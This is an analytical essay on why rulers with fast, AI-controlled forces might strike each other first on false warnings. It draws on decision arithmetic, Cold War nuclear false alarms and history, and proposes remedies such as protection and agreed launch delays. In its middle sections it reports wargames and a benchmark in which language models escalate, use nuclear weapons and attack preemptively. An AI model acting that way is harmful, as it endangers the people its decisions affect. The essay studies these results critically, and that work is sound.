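Suppose peace is worth 0.5 to a ruler and striking at once is worth 0.4. Without a warning he leaves his colleague alone. Now a warning arrives that is true with probability *q*. If he waits and it is false, he keeps his 0.5. If he waits and it is true, the blow leaves him with 0.05 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

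0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.05 × *q* = 0.5 − 0.45*q*,

which drops below 0.4 once *q* is above 0.22. He should strike on a warning that is probably false, because a mistaken strike costs him 0.1 and a mistaken wait costs him 0.35.

If protection raises what the ruler keeps after an attack from 0.05 to 0.3, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.2*q*, and striking is better than waiting only when *q* is above 0.5.

The chance that a warning is true depends on the detector and on how often real strikes happen. Suppose a real strike comes on one day in a thousand, and the detector catches 99 percent of strikes and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of days without one. In 100,000 days, it gives 99 true warnings and 999 false ones, so about 9 percent of warnings are true. If the false alarm rate is 0.2 percent instead, about 33 percent are true.

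A better detector can thus lead an unprotected ruler to attack. He ignores every warning from the poor detector but strikes at the first warning from the good one. That warning comes after about eleven months on average, and two times in three the other ruler will have done nothing. The protected ruler waits with either detector.

| False alarms on | Real strike on 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 100 |
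|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days | 1% true | 9% true | 50% true |
| 0.2% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.05% | 17% | 66% | 95% |

Trust among the rulers therefore matters at least as much as the equipment. In the left-hand column, where the coalition expects one attack in 27 years, an unprotected ruler has no reason to strike even with the best of the three detectors. In the right-hand column, where the coalition is in crisis, even the worst detector is enough to make him attack.

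Rulers can also push each other from one column toward the next. Suppose the first ruler is unprotected, has the good detector and strikes on every warning. The second now faces a real strike on about 0.3 percent of days instead of 0.1 percent, because the first ruler's false alarms also lead to strikes. The second ruler has only the poor detector, but 23 percent of his warnings are now true, just over the threshold, so he starts striking on warnings too. His detector gives many false alarms, so the first ruler now faces a strike on 1.1 percent of days, and 85 percent of the first ruler's warnings are true. At that level even a protected ruler would attack, though neither ruler wanted a fight at the beginning. Thomas Schelling called this process the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

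Two features of real strikes make the example less alarming. If a colleague has already launched, his guards are probably ready, so striking him is worth less than striking a man who suspects nothing. If it is worth 0.2 instead of 0.4 when the warning is true, the unprotected ruler's threshold rises from 22 to 40 percent, and the protected ruler never gains by striking, however sure he is. Uncertainty about who sent the attack also weakens the case for striking. Suppose a warning does not identify the attacker, four colleagues are equally suspect, and hitting the wrong one leaves the ruler with 0.05 if the attack is real. He should then strike only if the warning is more than 53 percent likely to be true. A frightened man may not reason like this, and he may already suspect one colleague more than the others.

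A second detector would help much more, if he has time to consult it. Suppose it works on a different principle but also catches 99 percent of strikes and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days. When both give a warning, the chance of a real strike rises from 9 to 91 percent. When only the first does, the chance falls to 0.1 percent, and in either case he knows what to do. The second detector helps this much only if the two can't fail for the same reason, so two detectors that run the same software may be little better than one.

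### Three nuclear false alarms

The best record of leaders and officers under this kind of pressure comes from the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defense headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had run a training scenario on a computer connected to the live warning system. Fighters took off, but officers checked the direct readings from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and within minutes they knew the alarm was false. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later sent President Carter a worried letter about it.

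In June 1980, a faulty computer chip twice caused American screens to show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that no attack was under way. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

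In each case someone had a few minutes to compare the warning with independent evidence, or with common sense about what an attack would look like. Intercontinental missiles take around 30 minutes to arrive, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, while a drone launched from within the target's city takes one or two. Petrov's reasoning also relied on knowing how his enemy would fight. Nobody yet knows how a strike between co-rulers with AI-controlled forces would begin, so five drones might be a malfunction or the whole attack.

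The nuclear officers also had much more reason to doubt a warning than a minister would. A mistaken launch would have killed millions of people and brought a real attack in return. In the example, this would make striking worth no more than being struck, 0.05, so only certainty would justify it. By comparison, a minister who mistakenly killed a colleague would lose that colleague and perhaps the trust of the others. The nuclear record therefore shows that complicated warning systems produce false alarms, but it is much weaker evidence about whether co-rulers would respond to them as patiently.

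Calm officers may also be a poor guide to what political leaders would do. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality test in which the participant plays an American president with about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles. They ran it with students and Washington policy professionals from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. In a seminar announcement from the program, they say the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide with missiles on the way.

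The options shown to a decision-maker also seem to affect whether he launches. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, a blog post on decision research, reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, but most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't. A ruler could have his alarm screen show "wait" as prominently as "attack". This would be easy to do, but he would have to think of it before a crisis.

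### Wargames with machines

Two older studies started much of the discussion of how machines behave in a crisis. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND wargame, people played governments in a future crisis in East Asia and could choose how much autonomy to give their forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented nations. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted this design to study legal and moral harm.

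RAND ran a single game, and the models of early 2024 are long out of date, so newer experiments carry more weight. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won.

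Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Its median highest move rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games instead of six of six, partly because it kept predicting restraint from an opponent that had stopped showing any.

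This evidence that short decision time leads to attack seems weaker than it first looks. The scenarios with deadlines also described worse consequences of defeat, so, as Payne concedes, the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the stakes. A deadline in this game also meant a last chance to act, not less time to think, since the models could reason for as long as usual on every turn. And the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so a model that escalated when it was losing was partly just playing well.

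One of Payne's scenarios comes close to the case of two frightened rulers. Both players were told that the enemy was about to launch, that whoever struck first would probably survive and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation." Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another game Claude noted significant gaps in its intelligence on the enemy, opened with no escalation and eventually won. The same warning led Gemini to attack, while Claude questioned how reliable it was, much as Petrov did.

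Payne also found that the side the scenario cast as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which he interprets as a modest first-mover advantage. If both sides were equally likely to win, the aggressor would still win at least 10 of 18 games about 41 percent of the time. Because both sides moved at the same time, the count also provides little evidence about surprise.

A ruler might ask such a model for advice instead of giving it command. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual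 use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers. Nuclear use was nearly universal in Payne's games, which also included GPT-5.2, so the gap probably comes more from the difference between answering one question and trying to win a long game than from anything fixed in the models.

For a ruler with three minutes, the more worrying result is that a model often answered the same prompt differently. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Three of the eight models also chose the nuclear options more often when the prompt said that the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. A coup warning is also a message that someone's survival is at risk. A ruler could protect himself a little by asking the question five times, which takes seconds, and treating a split answer as a reason to wait.

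The experiment closest to the co-rulers' problem does not involve nuclear weapons. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model play a simple game against each other. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking alone, second best if nobody attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if only the other player attacks. He ran 80 games in each of four versions, with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

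| Version | Games ending in war | One-sided attacks | Attacks by two or more at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 25 | 27 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 14 | 51 |
| Two players, told there are ten rounds | 100% | 28 | 52 |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% | 27 | 7 |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, before any ruler had done anything to provoke an attack. GPT-5 often reasoned in writing, as the unprotected ruler did, that attacking avoids the worst outcome whatever the other side does. Sonnet fought no wars in that version, so the models differ greatly.

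When players could exchange messages, most of the wars in which both sides attacked disappeared, but the number of one-sided attacks barely changed. Talk may calm players who would attack out of fear without stopping one who sees a chance to win. That is my interpretation of the counts, and Chupilkin warns against drawing conclusions about real leaders. His games also lean toward war because attacking alone is worth more than peace, whereas it was worth less than peace in the example with warnings.

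### How rare preemptive attacks have been

The main objection to the idea that short decision time pushes rulers to strike first is that such attacks are rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Reiter (1995) examined the wars between states since 1816 and found three in which one side attacked mainly because it expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on its neighbors in 1967. He attributes this rarity partly to politics, since a state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of others. In October 1973 Israel's government learned some hours in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but Golda Meir decided against striking first, largely because she wanted American help afterwards.

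*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* reports a much larger share, with a best estimate that 29 percent of 79 major wars between states since Napoleon were either preemptive or preventive. A preemptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent, while a preventive one aims to stop a rival from growing stronger over months or years. Decision time matters mainly for preemptive attacks, so most of the difference from Reiter's count probably comes from preventive wars and looser coding. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that preemptive wars should be uncommon in theory because the advantage of going first is rarely large enough to meet Fearon's condition.

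That reasoning applies only partly to co-rulers. Wars between states are expensive and slow, and a state that absorbs the first blow usually survives to fight, as Israel did in 1973. A strike between co-rulers may be quick and need few resources, and it may leave its victim unable to fight back, so preemption should be more common among co-rulers than among states. Reiter's political explanation applies better, because the other members of the coalition would have to wonder whether a ruler who struck on a rumor would do it again.

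Fear has driven some attacks within ruling coalitions, but few closely fit the pattern of striking first because time is short. After Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrenty Beria controlled the Soviet police and security troops. On 26 June his colleagues, including Khrushchev and Malenkov, had army officers arrest him at a meeting of the leadership. Khrushchev later said that Beria had been preparing to seize power, though the evidence for an actual plan is thin. Fear seems to have driven this first strike, but the plotters prepared it carefully and chose their moment rather than reacting to a sudden alarm. Most attacks inside regimes seem to be opportunistic, which fits Sudduth's finding that dictators tend to purge rivals when the rivals are weak.

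One reply is that the absence of such attacks proves little because no ruler has yet had only a few minutes to decide. This seems right, within limits. Beria's colleagues faced bodyguards and barracks and had weeks to decide, but rulers facing machine forces might not.

A warning may also be a lie. In June 1934 Heinrich Himmler and Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the SS and its intelligence service, gave Hitler invented evidence that Ernst Röhm, the head of the Nazi party's own militia, was planning a revolt. Hitler had Röhm and dozens of others killed. It is unclear how far he believed the evidence, but Himmler's SS emerged much stronger. The arithmetic above treats false alarms as accidents that occur at a steady rate. A third ruler who wants two colleagues to destroy each other would send a false alarm deliberately, when they trust each other least, and a good detector would make that alarm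 more convincing.

### Protection and automatic responses

In the example, protection is the clearest remedy, because it reduces what a ruler stands to lose by waiting, whatever detector he has. The best protection for this purpose preserves his ability to respond later, for example through a deputy with his own keys, since a ruler who knows that his forces can still respond after his death has less reason to use them early.

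A ruler also has less reason to strike first when his colleague is protected. If that protection cuts the value of a strike from 0.4 to 0.3, an unprotected ruler should strike only on a warning that is at least 44 percent likely to be true, and a protected ruler should wait until he is certain. The coalition is therefore most stable when everyone has protection, and a ruler has some interest in paying for his rival's.

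Machines can also protect a ruler without attacking anybody. Suppose software seals the doors, moves him to a shelter and wakes his staff at every warning, and that each lockdown sets him back 0.01 through disruption and embarrassment. If it raises his position after a real blow from 0.05 to 0.3, it is worthwhile once a warning is 4 percent likely to be true. With the poor detector he would lock down about four times a year. He loses the 0.01 whether he then attacks or waits, so it doesn't affect that choice. Because waiting is now safer, an attack makes sense only when the warning is more than 50 percent likely to be true, and a warning from the good detector no longer justifies one. But a colleague may mistake the lockdown for the last step before a strike, much as Brezhnev had reason to wonder about the American alert in 1979. This problem should be smaller if fewer drones take off during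 a lockdown.

Horowitz (2019) argues in *When Speed Kills* that autonomous weapons could make crises less stable because they fight faster than people can follow. A government that fears losing at machine speed may feel that it must attack early or hand more decisions to machines to keep up. Handing over those decisions removes the human hesitation that ended the false nuclear alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. Horowitz also points out that countries can't easily verify how autonomous another's weapons are, because that depends on software, so each side may assume the worst.

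If two co-rulers both order their machines to strike on any warning, and each detector gives a false alarm on 0.2 percent of days, the chance of an accidental war within a year is 77 percent. If the false alarm rate is 1 percent, the chance is above 99.9 percent. Real machines would use more evidence than a single alarm, and two detectors on each side would greatly lower these chances. But the machines would also react to each other, and nobody can test the two systems together in advance, because neither ruler would lend his out.

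Delegation works better if it takes effect only after the ruler is gone. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which would let a small crew in a deep bunker order a nuclear launch if an attack had destroyed the country's leaders. People who knew the system have argued that it made leaders less likely to launch in haste, because they no longer had to act on an uncertain warning to be sure of retaliating. Machines that act only once their ruler is dead or has been silent for an hour would have the same effect between co-rulers. They might also deter attacks. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems appeared more credible because they left people less control. But the machines could also act by mistake if a ruler had only lost his phone signal.

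### Agreed delays

Co-rulers could also agree to delay the launch of their forces. Suppose no armed machine may leave its compound until ten minutes after its owner gives the order, and the order automatically alerts every other ruler. The target in the first example then has thirteen minutes instead of three. His staff can check the alarm against a second detector and telephone the colleague.

Short pauses have worked between machines. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several percent in a few minutes, an exchange in Chicago halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. Its price then stopped falling and began to recover. The exchange could impose the pause because it ran the market. Nobody could impose one on co-rulers, so each would have to trust that his colleagues' machines really had the pause built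 in.

A delay that exists only in software is hard to trust, for the reason Horowitz gives about autonomy. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but neither could check the other's settings, and crews could restore the targets within minutes. Physical delays are easier to see. For decades China stored most of its nuclear warheads away from its missiles. Rulers could similarly store their attack drones' batteries in a different district under joint guard, with each ruler keeping only the machines that stay at his own residence.

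In a crisis, this arrangement gives an advantage to the first ruler to fetch his batteries. Rivals who see a truck on the wrong road could therefore rush to fetch theirs, starting the race that the delay was meant to prevent. The delay must be long enough for every ruler to fetch his batteries. This slower race is probably still better than one that lasts two minutes, because people can take part in it and someone can call it off.

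GPT-5 proposed a version of the same idea in some of Chupilkin's games with messages. A player who wanted to end the peace would first announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", so that neither side could surprise the other. Nothing enforced the rule, and GPT-5 was the most warlike of the four models, with 96.3 percent of its games across all versions ending in war. Still, frightened players could reasonably want such a rule. An announced attack gives both sides the third-best outcome instead of giving one the best and the other the worst, so a player who keeps the rule has little to gain from attacking.

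Deadlines, as distinct from delays, made things worse in both Payne's and Chupilkin's experiments. When Chupilkin told the players that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, 60 of the 80 in the first round, because each player reasoned backward from the last. Co-rulers can set deadlines without meaning to, for example by publishing the date on which one minister's command authority will pass to another or one force will receive much better software. The side that stands to lose then knows how long it has to act. Making such changes in small steps, or for everyone on the same day, would avoid giving anyone a last chance to act.

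None of this slows another ruler who attacks through the network, because he has no drones to hold back. The victims of the 2026 intrusions often took days to notice them, so a ruler facing such an attack would have no warning to misread and no decision time to extend. That ruler could still fear an attack, and whether he acts on the fear depends on how much of his force he expects to keep if he is right and does nothing.
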